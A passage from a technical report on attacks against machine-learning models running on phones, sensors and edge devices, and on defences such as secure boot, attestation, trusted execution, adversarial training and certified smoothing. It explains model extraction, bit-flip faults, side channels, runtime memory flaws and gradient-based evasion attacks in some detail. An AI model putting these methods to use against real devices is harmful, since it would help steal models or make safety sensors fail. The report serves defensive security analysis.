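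An app can store its model encrypted and decrypt it only to run it. This protects the model from someone who can only unpack the app or read the device's storage. But the processor needs the decrypted parameters to run the model, so they appear in memory. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) explains that someone with privileged access to a running phone can capture them as the app passes the model to the software that runs it. An attacker didn't need this access for SafetyCore, a Google component that checks images for sensitive content, because its model could be recovered from the stored files.

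In a pilot study, *THEMIS* (2025) found that a known technique for capturing models after decryption failed on nearly half of the encrypted ones. Sometimes the captured model lacked a description of its inputs and outputs, and sometimes the app used a decryption function that the extraction tool didn't recognise. Both problems mainly hamper automated copying, since a competitor who wanted one particular model could work around them by hand. The pilot covered only "several" apps, so its failure rate is no better a general estimate than the 66% success rate from 2020.

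Decryption adds little delay if it happens only when the device starts. Ascon took about 52 cycles per byte for long messages on the larger processor without AES instructions. At that speed, the sensor would need about 16 million cycles to decrypt a 300-kilobyte model, or 0.13 seconds at 120 megahertz. A simple microcontroller would probably take longer, but the delay would hardly matter in a factory.

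Storing the decryption key safely is harder. If the key is in the app's code, anyone who can take the app apart can look for it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* also found developers who used the same encrypted model in several apps, so breaking one app exposed the model in all of them.

### How a few flipped bits can ruin a network

An attacker can change a running model without replacing the model file by flipping bits in memory. Voltage spikes can do this, and so can Rowhammer, an attack that reads neighbouring memory cells so rapidly that it disturbs the stored charge.

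The effect depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit number normally has one bit for its sign, eight for the exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, and 23 for the remaining digits. Flipping the lowest bit of the vibration model's parameter 0.4273 changes it by about 0.00000003, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.5 × 10³⁸, which overwhelms every later calculation that uses it.

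University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, an attack of this kind. The researchers flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, and found that flipping one exponent bit in a parameter could greatly reduce a model's accuracy. They consider shared cloud computers most at risk. Small edge devices use other kinds of memory, so this result doesn't show that the attack would work on them.

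Quantisation limits the damage from a single bit flip because an 8-bit integer has no exponent. Flipping the top bit of the stored 43, which determines the sign, changes it to −85, so the parameter becomes −0.85 instead of 0.43. No single flip can change the parameter more, and in a large network most changes of this size do little harm.

A carefully chosen flip can still reverse a prediction. Suppose the last layer of the vibration model multiplies the values 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 by the parameters 0.43, 0.40 and 0.20. The score is

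1.0 × 0.43 + 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.85

which is above the alarm threshold of 0.5. After the flip, the first parameter is −0.85 and the score falls to −0.43, so the sensor reports "normal". An attacker with a copy of the model can use gradients to predict which flips would increase its error most. The scaling factors are another weak point, since many parameters share each one and changing it distorts all of them at once.

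Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word, usually enough to correct one flipped bit in the word and detect two. On chips without it, software can periodically recalculate the hash of the parameters, but it may miss a flip that causes a false prediction between checks.

### Protecting parameters outside the chip

Accelerators are chips, or parts of chips, designed for neural network calculations. They often keep parameters in separate memory chips, and an attacker who opens the device can tap or alter the signals on the wires between the accelerator and the memory. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual protection, a form of authenticated encryption adapted for memory. The accelerator encrypts each block of data using its address and a version number that rises with every write, and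 adds a tag to detect changes. To detect an attacker putting back an old block with its old tag, the accelerator also combines the tags in a tree of hashes and keeps the top of the tree on the chip.

The extra reads slow the accelerator. An 8-byte tag for every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to the data it must fetch, not counting the tree. With 512-byte blocks, the tags add only 1.6%, but the accelerator has to read all 512 bytes to verify any of them. Encryption can also become a bottleneck. One AES circuit handles 16 bytes at a time, so some designs use four circuits in parallel, which takes up space on the chip.

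Xuan and colleagues save space by deriving more secret bits from a single AES circuit, and they choose block sizes to match the order in which the network reads its parameters. They report that, in simulations, their design is 12.3% faster and 87.6% more energy-efficient than earlier protected designs. These figures don't show how much slower the accelerator is than one with no protection. They also assume that attackers can't observe the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions.

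### What power, timing and emissions reveal

A side channel is information that leaks through the physical effects of a calculation. For example, a chip's power use varies slightly with the bits it processes. An attacker can therefore test guesses at a secret number by predicting how power use would vary across many known inputs and comparing each prediction with measurements, since the right guess usually matches best. The same approach can reveal encryption keys, and an attacker who obtains the key that authenticates model updates can send the device a false model.

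Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe two attacks that use timing. In one, malicious software on an edge device measured how quickly it could read from the shared cache, a small, fast memory. These timings revealed a model's structure and the size of its input images, which made attempts to copy the model up to 5.8 times as effective as they were without that information. In the other, researchers timed each operation on a mobile graphics processor and identified a model's structure with 97.2% accuracy, even after the names of the operations had been disguised.

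Other attacks recover the data a model is processing. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used electromagnetic emissions to recover inputs from Google's Coral Edge TPU, a commercial low-power accelerator. They point out that edge devices often process biometric features or medical images. Encrypted storage and memory do not prevent this attack, because the chip has already decrypted the data it is using.

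Masking reduces the information leaked through power use, but it can take too many processor cycles for a small sensor. A supplier might mask only the short calculations that use encryption keys and leave the much longer model calculations unmasked.

### Accelerators that bypass the operating system

On an ordinary processor, the operating system prevents one app from reading another's memory. An accelerator often works directly on memory that it shares with the main processor, and may lack information about which parts each app is allowed to use. A malicious app can exploit this by having the accelerator read or write memory that the app can't access. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a component with broad privileges misuses them for one that lacks them.

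In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) examined accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. They used a language model and conventional program analysis to determine how each one handles memory. The attack was feasible on six of the seven, affecting more than 128 chip designs and more than 100 million devices. The vendors acknowledged the work.

The number of devices actually at risk is probably much lower, because the attacker must first run a program that can use the accelerator. An attacker could plausibly do this on a phone or an edge server that runs software from several companies, but would have far fewer opportunities on a vibration sensor that runs only the supplier's code.

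If the accelerator can write to the operating system's memory, an attacker may be able to switch off the code that verifies the model's signature. Danduri and Machiry propose checking the accelerator's memory requests when needed, which slowed execution by about 15% in a simulator. They give no measurements on real devices.

Graphics processors can expose the rest of a computer in a similar way. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack that took over an entire test computer in under 20 seconds through an RTX A6000 and a flaw in its driver.

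### Flaws in the software that runs models

A runtime is the software that loads a model file and carries out its calculations. Llama.cpp, one of the most widely used, is a free program that runs language models on phones, laptops and local servers. Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio are built on it. One of the factories might run it on an edge server to answer technicians' questions without sending maintenance records to an outside company.

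Researchers at the security company Cyera found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, trace them to the way the software manages memory. It is written in C and C++, languages that leave programmers to allocate and release memory themselves. The flaws occur in three places:

- In code that connects Android apps to the runtime, one part of an app can release a model's memory while another part is still using it. An attacker who controls what takes its place may be able to run code with the app's permissions. Cyera's researchers demonstrated this against sample code that many projects had copied.
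- The server version can unload an idle model to save memory. If a request arrives during unloading, the server may continue to use memory that it has already released.
- A model file states how large its contents are. If the runtime trusts a false size, it can read or write beyond the memory set aside for the file.

The two server flaws each score 9.2 out of 10 for severity under the latest version of the scoring system, but 8.1 under the previous one. They are exploitable only if the operator has switched on idle unloading and the attacker can reach the server, which doesn't require a password by default.

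When Tokarev and Itach checked a version from 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws remained unpatched, including both server flaws. They published their own patches. Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility* says that several reports to the project were closed without a fix. The maintainers may see the dispute differently, and Cyera sells data security services. Some of the five flaws may have been fixed since, so operators should check the current version.

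Sen, Longoria and Liu (2026) warn in *LIMA* that local runtimes often load model files shared by online communities, which can carry malicious content. A signature lets the operator reject files from unknown sources, but it doesn't guarantee that a trusted file is safe to load. Agyemang and colleagues found that Apple's own hand-gesture model crashed the company's software in all four attempts on ordinary Mac hardware. The software appeared to read past the end of the model's parameters. Apple reproduced the crash and decided it wasn't a security vulnerability, and the researchers agreed.

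A runtime can limit the damage by checking every size in a model file before using it. An operator can also run the runtime in a restricted process without access to other data, require a password, and keep the server off public networks.

### Secure boot and its weakest link

Secure boot protects the code that performs all the other checks. When the device is switched on, it runs a small program from the boot ROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes in the chip. This program verifies the signature of a second program before starting it, and the second program then verifies the operating system. The operating system can verify the application and its model. If someone has replaced any of them, the device does not continue.

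A mistake in the boot ROM undermines the whole boot chain. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) reports such a flaw in seven series of Qualcomm chips. It allows someone with physical access to bypass secure boot and run any code with the highest privileges, though the advisory rates the attack as highly complex. According to Kaspersky (2026), manufacturers use the affected chips in products including phones, tablets, car components and connected devices. Software updates generally can't repair a boot ROM, so owners who can't replace the device have to restrict physical access to it.

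Secure boot may also accept an old version of the software that the supplier signed before discovering a flaw in it. To prevent this, the chip can store a minimum version number that can only increase. The startup check takes little computation, since the processor mainly calculates a hash of each program and verifies a signature. But like Apple's seal, the check doesn't show what happens to the device afterwards.

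### What attestation can prove

Secure boot makes a decision inside the device. Attestation allows someone elsewhere to check what the device is running. Suppose the supplier's server wants to check a vibration sensor before accepting its reports. It sends a fresh random number *n*. Protected code in the sensor calculates the hash *H* of the software and model, then signs it together with *n*, using a private key *k* stored in the chip:

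σ = Sign(k, H(software, model), n)

The server verifies the signature σ and compares the hash with its list of approved versions. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old response. If someone has added a hidden bypass to the model, the hash won't match any on the list.

Attestation is only as reliable as the signing key and the code that takes the measurement. An attacker who extracts the key can sign a correct hash on behalf of a compromised sensor. The New Indian Express reported in May 2026 that researchers at ETH Zurich had found a flaw in AMD's EPYC server processors that could allow a malicious cloud provider to forge attestations. AMD issued patches. EPYC chips aren't found in small sensors, but attestation on any device depends on similar hardware protections.

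Attestation also describes the device at only one moment, so a bit that flips in memory a minute later won't appear in the report. Measuring more often shortens the gap between checks but uses more battery power. A correct report proves only that the model is the version the supplier approved, not that the model is good.

### Running a model in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment can protect a model while it is running. Arm's TrustZone, a common example, divides the processor into a normal world and a secure world. Software in the normal world can't read memory in the secure world. The device can decrypt the model inside the secure world and return only the answer, so malware in the main operating system can't read the parameters.

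*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) applies this idea to a microcontroller with TrustZone-M, a version of TrustZone for small chips. The owner of a model can authorise a customer to run it on such a device without revealing it. The design needs a direct memory access controller that respects the boundary between the two worlds, since an ordinary one could copy protected memory. The design doesn't cover side channels, induced faults or changes to the hardware, which are the attacks that physical access makes possible.

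Sen and Dasgupta also warn that these environments reduce performance and remain vulnerable to some side channels. The software inside them can also have flaws, such as one that let a trusted application on Qualcomm chips read another application's sensor connection.

The slowdown varies greatly with the design. *ACAI* (2023) extended Arm's newer protection for virtual machines to accelerators and tested it on a simulator. This added an average of 49 times the normal running time in its encrypted mode and 0.7 times in its protected mode. A prediction that normally takes 100 milliseconds would take about 5 seconds in the encrypted mode and 170 milliseconds in the protected mode. Only the protected mode would be fast enough for most cameras or vehicles.

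Large models may not fit in protected memory. *TEE-X* (2026) addresses this by dividing vision models into modules and choosing where to save computation based on how sensitive accuracy is to each module. It reports speeds close to a graphics processor's with the whole model in TrustZone's secure memory.

### Splitting a model between protected and ordinary memory

Protecting only part of the model takes fewer computing resources than protecting all of it. The device might keep the last few layers in the secure world and run the rest from ordinary memory on a fast accelerator. The supplier hopes the exposed part is useless without the hidden part.

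Hiding only some of a model's layers often fails to protect it, because developers usually start with a public model and adjust it to their task. An attacker can copy the exposed layers, replace the hidden ones with layers from the public model and retrain only those replacements. The values that pass between the exposed and hidden layers give further clues. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list retraining, knowledge of public models and leaked intermediate values among the ways to steal a model.

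Splitting is even less useful against tampering. If the first layers of the vibration model run in ordinary memory, malware can change them to output healthy-looking values for every vibration, and the protected layers will then calculate correctly from false data. *TEE-X* cites the security limits of splitting as a reason to keep the entire model in trusted memory.

Keeping the whole model together may still be practical on a small sensor. A 300-kilobyte model is tiny compared with a vision model, and a chip with TrustZone-M might have room for it if the supplier plans the memory carefully. Splitting the model is more attractive on phones and cameras, where models are larger and the accelerator saves more time.

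### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, will legally require many manufacturers to protect their products against tampering. It covers most hardware and software sold in the European Union that can connect to another device or a network. Vehicles and medical devices that already fall under certain EU safety rules are exempt.

The act requires manufacturers to assess the security risks of a product and protect it accordingly. They must guard stored data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and protect confidential data, for example with encryption. They may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The act doesn't prescribe secure boot, attestation or a trusted execution environment,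 so a maker of simple sensors can argue that cheaper measures are enough for the risk.

Manufacturers are also responsible for software they take from others. A company that builds llama.cpp into a commercial product must check that the component doesn't weaken the product's security. If it finds a vulnerability in the component, it must tell the maintainers and fix the problem in its own product.

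Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The reporting requirements cover products already on the market, but the design requirements generally don't apply to units sold before the 2027 date unless someone substantially modifies them later. A factory that buys vibration sensors in November 2027 could therefore be using them ten years later without the protections the act requires in new ones.

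## How does an evasion attack fool a model on a device?

An evasion attack can fool even a sensor with an intact model, a valid signature and authenticated readings. The attacker only needs to present the right input, such as a faint extra vibration or a printed pattern.

### How small changes add up

The easiest model to attack is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a stripped-down vibration model has three inputs, the strength of the vibration at three frequencies, and reports "faulty" when the score is above 0. Its weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. For the input 1, 1, 1 the score is

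0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4

so the sensor reports a fault.

Now let an attacker change each input by at most *e*. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. Each change moves the score by *e* times the size of that weight, and together they move it by

e(|0.5| + |−0.3| + |0.2|) = e × 1.0

No other changes within the limit can lower the score further, because the change to each input already lowers it as much as possible. At *e* = 0.5 the altered input is 0.5, 1.5, 0.5. The score becomes 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.1, and the sensor reports "normal". Any *e* above 0.4 would have been enough.

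Changing a value of 1 by 0.5 is easy to notice, but real models have far more inputs, so an attack can change each one by much less. If a model has *n* inputs with weights of equal size *w*, an attack that changes each input by *e* moves the score by *enw*. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by only about *ew*√*n*, because most of the changes cancel out. With 1,024 inputs, the attack therefore moves the score about 32 times as far as noise does, so a model that copes well with noise in a factory can still fail against an attacker.

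An attacker may be physically unable to make some of the changes. Someone who clamps a small motor to the pump can add vibration at a chosen frequency but can't easily remove any. In the example, this attacker can use only the second input and has to raise it by more than 0.4 / 0.3, or about 1.33.

### One step or many

A neural network has no fixed weight for each input, so the attacker uses the gradient of the error *L* instead. The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the full *e* in the direction that increases the error:

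x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here *x* is the original input, *y* is the correct answer and ∇ₓL is the list of derivatives ∂L/∂xⱼ. The sign function keeps only whether each derivative is positive or negative. On a linear classifier, this is the attack above.

In a deeper network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of size *a* and recalculates the gradient each time:

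xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + a · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Proj keeps each value within *e* of the original. The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer by reducing the error for that answer instead of increasing it for the correct one.

Some researchers instead limit the total distance between the original and altered inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker can then change a few values a lot or many values slightly.

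### Attacks without the model's parameters

An attacker who can't calculate the model's gradients can craft an input that fools a similar model and hope that it also fools the target. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to separate the classes in similar ways. App developers make it easier by starting from public models. *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) describes an attack that finds the public model most like an app's own and targets that. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that this was more than three times as successful as blind attacks on all ten apps tested.

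Query attacks work on the target directly. If the model returns a score *f*, the attacker can estimate its slope for one input value by nudging that value up and down by a small amount *h*:

slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

An attacker needs 2,048 queries to estimate one complete gradient for a model with 1,024 inputs. Better search methods need far fewer. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite GenDroid, which took an average of 77 queries to fool the Android malware detector Drebin, compared with more than 1,000 for earlier methods. That figure is a poor guide to attacks that use photographs or vibrations, because malware is a rather different kind of input.

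Many small devices reveal no score at all, only a decision such as an alarm. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, attacked models under this restriction by combining queries with transfer:

1. A microcontroller posed as the target's camera, sent it 50,000 pictures and watched its output pins to see how it classified each one.
2. The researchers trained a larger, full-precision network on those answers. It agreed with the target on 82–84% of pictures in the main tests.
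3. They calculated gradient attacks on this copy and sent the altered pictures to the target.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the one-step attack cut the accuracy of an 8-bit model from 85.3% to 50.0%, and the iterated attack cut it to 38.0%. Collecting the model's outputs would take about half an hour on the fastest of three commercial boards and 3.4 hours on the slowest.

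The attack was much weaker on a model that only decides whether a picture contains a person. The one-step version reduced accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4%, and the iterated version did slightly worse. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a model with two classes has a simpler boundary, so an attacker must change a picture more to cross it.

They also gave the attacker a large advantage, because the 50,000 pictures came from the dataset used to train the target. A rival of the vibration sensor's supplier would rarely have the supplier's recordings, though it could make its own on a similar pump. An authenticated link between sensor and processor, like Noori and Shepherd's, would reject the false camera. The attacker would then have to show pictures to the real camera, which is slower and adds noise.

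### What possession of the device adds

Someone who has copied the model file can skip the queries, but models on phones usually come in a format that can't calculate gradients. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, built a tool called REOM to restore that ability. It converts a TensorFlow Lite file into ONNX, an open exchange format, and then into PyTorch, a framework that can calculate gradients.

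Existing converters converted only 16 of 244 models from Android apps. REOM repairs the parts they can't handle. It turns 8-bit parameters back into ordinary decimals and rebuilds mobile-only operations from standard ones. If it doesn't recognise an operation, it looks for a standard one with a similar name and checks on 100 random inputs that the two give nearly the same output. REOM converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6%). The other 18 used custom or outdated operations that it couldn't match. On nine tasks, the converted models' accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the originals'.

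Zhou and colleagues report that REOM raised attack success from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller. Both percentages come from one model that classifies general photographs, but they use different limits on the total distance. The table compares the same iterated attack on that model at equal distances.

| Total distance allowed | Success using a similar public model | Success using the converted model |
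|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.56% | 89.03% |
| 0.1 | 5.62% | 96.14% |
| 1.0 | 10.23% | 99.65% |

This model was unusually easy to fool with tiny changes, so its headline figures are not typical. On the other eight models, the attack's success rate at a distance of 0.01 ranged from 0.6% to 72.5%. At a distance of 1.0, the attack succeeded on at least 96% of pictures for every model, while attacks through a similar public model succeeded on between 2% and 41%. Having the model file therefore helped the attacker in all nine cases.

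The difference was even greater when the attacker wanted one specific wrong answer. At a distance of 1.0, attacks through the converted models succeeded 72% to 99.9% of the time, compared with less than 11% through public ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest splitting a model across several files or disguising the names of its operations. Both would slow an attacker down without making the model itself harder to fool, and would take extra time or memory on the phone.

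It is less clear how many apps are exposed. Tsiatsikas and colleagues state that a tool called TIM found 47% of 1,250 commercial apps potentially vulnerable. The published abstract of *TIM* (2024) contains neither figure and describes tests on 100 models. They may have mixed up several studies in their review. DeMistify, the model-reuse tool, worked on exactly 1,250 apps, and *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (2022) reports a success rate of 47.35% on 245 models. Standard attack methods worked directly on only 6.53% of those models, and the researchers had to adapt their approach to reach 47.35%.

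In *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models*, an earlier paper that appears to describe the same tool, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) rebuilt 100 commercial models together with the code that prepares their inputs. The median time was 17 seconds on a desktop computer. An iterated attack defeated 56 of the models when changes to the input were limited to 8, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, and 78 when the limit was 16.

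These counts are less alarming than they sound. Wu and colleagues tested each model on just 20 pictures and counted it as vulnerable if the attack spoiled at least 60% of the results. Of the 100 models, only one compares faces, while 54 restyle photographs for uses such as photo editing, where a failure spoils a picture but seldom endangers anyone.

### Attacks in front of the camera

A pattern on a real object has to keep working as the camera moves. The attacker therefore searches for one pattern that fools the model across many simulated views. If *T*₁ to *Tₘ* are different sizes, angles and positions, the attacker chooses the pattern *p* that maximises

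(1/m) Σ L(Tᵢ(x, p), y)

instead of the error on a single picture.

Wu and colleagues used this approach on an app that recognises hot dogs. They cut a knife out of a photograph, made 50 versions of it at different sizes and angles, and searched for a tablecloth pattern that would make the app classify the knife as a hot dog. With the printed cloth on the table, the app's confidence that the knife was a hot dog rose from 0.006 to 0.97. They note that the mistake could injure a blind user who relied on the app.

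Paper tape on the road also misled the lane detector in a navigation app, after the tape's length and position were calculated from 20 photographs. In a third app, a calculated background of dotted lines reduced the confidence score for a receipt from 0.99 to 0.096. A random background left the score at 0.99, which suggests that the calculated pattern caused the failure and not just the clutter. These demonstrations cover only three apps and don't include success rates over a range of distances and lighting.

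Huckelberry and colleagues warn of similar tricks against small devices, such as a sticker on a number plate that hides the car from a parking monitor. An attacker would only have to calculate the pattern once, and it could work on every device with the same model. However, the researchers fed altered pictures into the boards electronically, so their experiments don't show that a sticker would still work when the light and angle change.

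### Does quantisation protect a model?

An 8-bit model usually rounds the values passing through it as well as its parameters, so its output changes in steps instead of smoothly. With a scale of 0.01, for example, the model stores both 0.4273 and 0.4274 as 43. An attacker who changes a value from one to the other sees no change in the output and calculates a gradient of zero. The gradient is undefined at the points where the output jumps from one step to the next.

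A large enough change to the value still affects the output, though. If the attacker raises the value by 0.1, the stored number rises by 10 and the output changes about as much as it would without rounding. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes this as gradient masking. The model looks robust because simple gradient attacks fail, but the inputs that fool it still exist.

Tests on CIFAR-10 show masking in practice. Huckelberry and colleagues compared the results of their own attack with those Costa and Pinto published in 2024. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

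| Attack | What the attacker sees | 8-bit model | Full-precision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (estimates gradients) | Scores | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square (random search, limit on each value) | Scores | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| Boundary | Decisions only | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| GeoDA | Decisions only | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Iterated attack on a copied model | Decisions only | 47.3 | 44.6 |

ZOO estimates slopes by making small changes to the input, and rounding defeated it completely. Yet attacks with less information did far more damage, which would make little sense if the 8-bit model were robust. The Boundary attack needed larger changes on the 8-bit model, up to 0.08 per value instead of 0.01. Quantisation may therefore give some protection against very small changes, or the rounding may only make the search less efficient. The attack on a copied model supports the second explanation, because it did similar damage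 to both versions with the same limit of 0.03.

Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. Their figures don't support this, because the attack harmed the full-precision model almost as much. The unusual result on the 8-bit model is that the score-based attacks failed. The comparison also favours their method, because the Square attack in the table could change each value by only 0.01, a third of the limit for their own attack.

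*AERIAL* (2026) tested for masking in models that decode brain signals. Under a direct attack, two 8-bit versions of one model were 22.5–22.6% accurate, compared with 22.8% for the full-precision version. Attacks calculated on one version worked almost equally well on the others. The gradients of one 8-bit version had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the full-precision gradients, where 1 means identical directions. On an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small edge computer, accuracy under attack was 27.8%, close to the 27.6% in the matching simulation. The computer ran some operations at full precision, so this wasn't a purely 8-bit test.

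These results give little support to NIST's claim that rounding makes models more vulnerable, or to the statement in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that transferred attacks often succeed more against quantised models. The differences are only a few percentage points or less, so an 8-bit model seems to be about as easy to fool as the original. An attacker who has the model file can also remove most of the obstacle that rounding creates, because REOM replaces the rounding operation with ordinary division and addition when it rebuilds a model, which restores the slopes.

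### Does pruning help?

Pruning shrinks a model by removing parameters that contribute little, usually the smallest ones. It doesn't hide gradients, so any protection would have to come from the change to the model itself.

In the linear example, the attacker needs an *e* larger than the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.4. Pruning the smallest weight, 0.2, reduces the score to 0.2 and the sum to 0.8. The attacker then only needs an *e* larger than 0.25, so the pruned model is easier to fool. Removing the weight of −0.3 instead would raise the score to 0.7 and reduce the sum to 0.7, so the attacker would need an *e* larger than 1.0.

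The effect of pruning therefore depends on which weights it removes and on the input. Developers also usually retrain a pruned network, which changes the remaining weights. A supplier has to test attacks on the finished model, because results for the original may not apply to it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model with the attacks it is likely to face. For each batch of recordings, the supplier calculates the most harmful changes within the limit, adds them to the recordings and trains the model to give the correct answers anyway. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that solve

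min over θ of the average of [max over |δⱼ| ≤ e of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the evasion attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training.

Adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on normal inputs. Suppose the value at one frequency differs by 1.0 on average between healthy and worn bearings, while the values at 100 other frequencies differ by 0.05 each. Ordinary training uses all of them, because the small differences add up. An attacker who can change every value by 0.1 can reverse each small difference but can reduce the large one only slightly. Adversarial training therefore makes the model rely on the frequency with the large difference, and the model loses whatever accuracy the others provided.

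The supplier does most of the computing. A ten-step attack requires ten additional gradient calculations for each training step, so a two-hour training run would take about 22 hours. One-step attacks need less computing, but a model trained against one may resist it by masking its gradients and still fail against an iterated attack.

Adversarial training adds no computation on the sensor if the model stays the same size, but resisting attacks often takes a larger network. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so the 300-kilobyte vibration model would grow to about 1.2 megabytes, too big for a board with 1 megabyte of storage. On the smallest chips, the supplier may have to choose between robustness and accuracy because there isn't room for a model that offers both.

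The protection also works mainly against the kind of change used in training. A model trained to withstand slight changes to every reading may still fail when an attacker adds a strong vibration at one frequency.

### Checking the input

An input check is meant to detect a crafted input before the device acts on the result. For example, the sensor can classify each recording before and after light smoothing. Natural vibrations should usually get the same label both times, but smoothing may disable a finely tuned perturbation. The second prediction roughly doubles the model's computing time and energy use. The check also raises false alarms when a genuine recording is near the threshold.

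An attacker who has the device also has the checking code. They can account for the smoothing and search for a vibration that the model labels "normal" both with and without it. The check makes this search harder, but testing the check only against attacks designed without knowledge of it will overstate how well it works.

Limiting how often a device makes predictions can slow an attacker who has to copy its model through queries. If a doorbell classified at most one picture every ten seconds, collecting 50,000 predictions would take nearly six days. An attacker with ten doorbells could do it in 14 hours, and one who had extracted the model file wouldn't need the predictions.

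### Certified smoothing

Adversarial training is tested against known attacks, so a better attack may defeat it later. Certified smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee against any attack up to a certain size. To do this, the device makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes a majority vote.

A small change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many votes. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the model answers "faulty" for at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is above one half. With two possible answers, no change with a total distance below

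R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

If the model classifies 930 of 1,000 noisy copies as "faulty", the supplier can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least about 90%. With σ = 0.25, the certified distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. An attacker who spreads this distance evenly over 1,024 readings can change each by only 0.01, because √1,024 × 0.01 = 0.32. The proof doesn't use gradients, so masking them can't inflate the result. The proof also holds for an 8-bit model if the device adds the noise before rounding.

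Smoothing is very slow on a small device. On the slowest board in *Breaking TinyML*, 50,000 queries took 3.4 hours, or about a quarter of a second each, so 1,000 would take about four minutes. A car can't wait that long to recognise a pedestrian. But a bearing wears out over weeks, so a sensor monitoring one could perhaps run one smoothed check a day alongside its usual predictions. The supplier could also reduce the number of copies, but would then get a smaller certified distance or less confidence in it.

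More noise increases the distance in the formula but makes the vibration harder to classify, even if the supplier trains the model on noisy recordings. The guarantee also covers only changes smaller than *R*, so it doesn't cover a rubber pad under the sensor, which changes the readings far more.

### Why the 2026 review found no matching defence

Given these defences, it is surprising that Tsiatsikas and colleagues matched none of the defence papers in their May 2026 review to adversarial attacks. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for peer-reviewed work from January 2019 to December 2025. They found 192 records on attacks and 80 on defences, or 260 in total after removing duplicates. They rejected 170 based on the title and abstract and another 29 after reading the full text.

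That left 61 papers, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. The introduction gives the total as 71. The review doesn't explain the difference, but the ten earlier surveys it also discusses would account for it.

The review puts six of the 17 attack papers under adversarial attacks. REOM isn't one of them, because the review classifies papers by their main technique and puts REOM under intellectual property. The review matches 27 defence papers to intellectual property, ten to data privacy, three each to integrity and physical attacks, and none to availability attacks.

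Both searches found only papers that used one of five phrases: "on-device inference", "edge inference", "on-device model", "mobile AI" or "TinyML". Researchers who make models robust often write about quantised or compressed networks instead. For example, the title of Costa and Pinto's 2024 paper includes "attacks and defenses for QNNs at the deep edge", where QNN stands for quantised neural network, but none of the five phrases. The phrases are also missing from the titles of *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), which is about attacks that place a conspicuous patch in a picture, and of the 2020 work it cites on making quantised networks more robust.

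The defence search also lacked terms such as "robustness" and "adversarial training". This matters less because the attack search included "adversarial" and the reviewers screened both sets of results together.

The selection rules may have removed more papers. A paper had to concern the inference phase on a small device, but adversarial training happens earlier and usually on large computers. Each paper also had to fit a threat or defence category. The five defence categories were model segmentation, access control, obfuscation and two kinds of work on trusted execution environments, and none of them suits a method that makes the model itself harder to fool.

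Even among the selected papers, the finding depends on how the reviewers classified them. They write that FakeNN, which divides a model between ordinary and protected memory, counters both model theft and adversarial attacks, but their table lists only theft and extraction. They also summarise an earlier TinyML survey, in which Huckelberry and colleagues considered adversarial training feasible on microcontrollers. The finding is therefore weak evidence that nobody has developed such defences. A search for "quantised", "embedded" and "robustness" would better show how many researchers have measured these defences on real devices.

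## What does federated learning defend against?

Federated learning removes some of the targets described so far, most importantly the central database of recordings, but it gives every factory a complete model in a form it can train and study.

### One round of training

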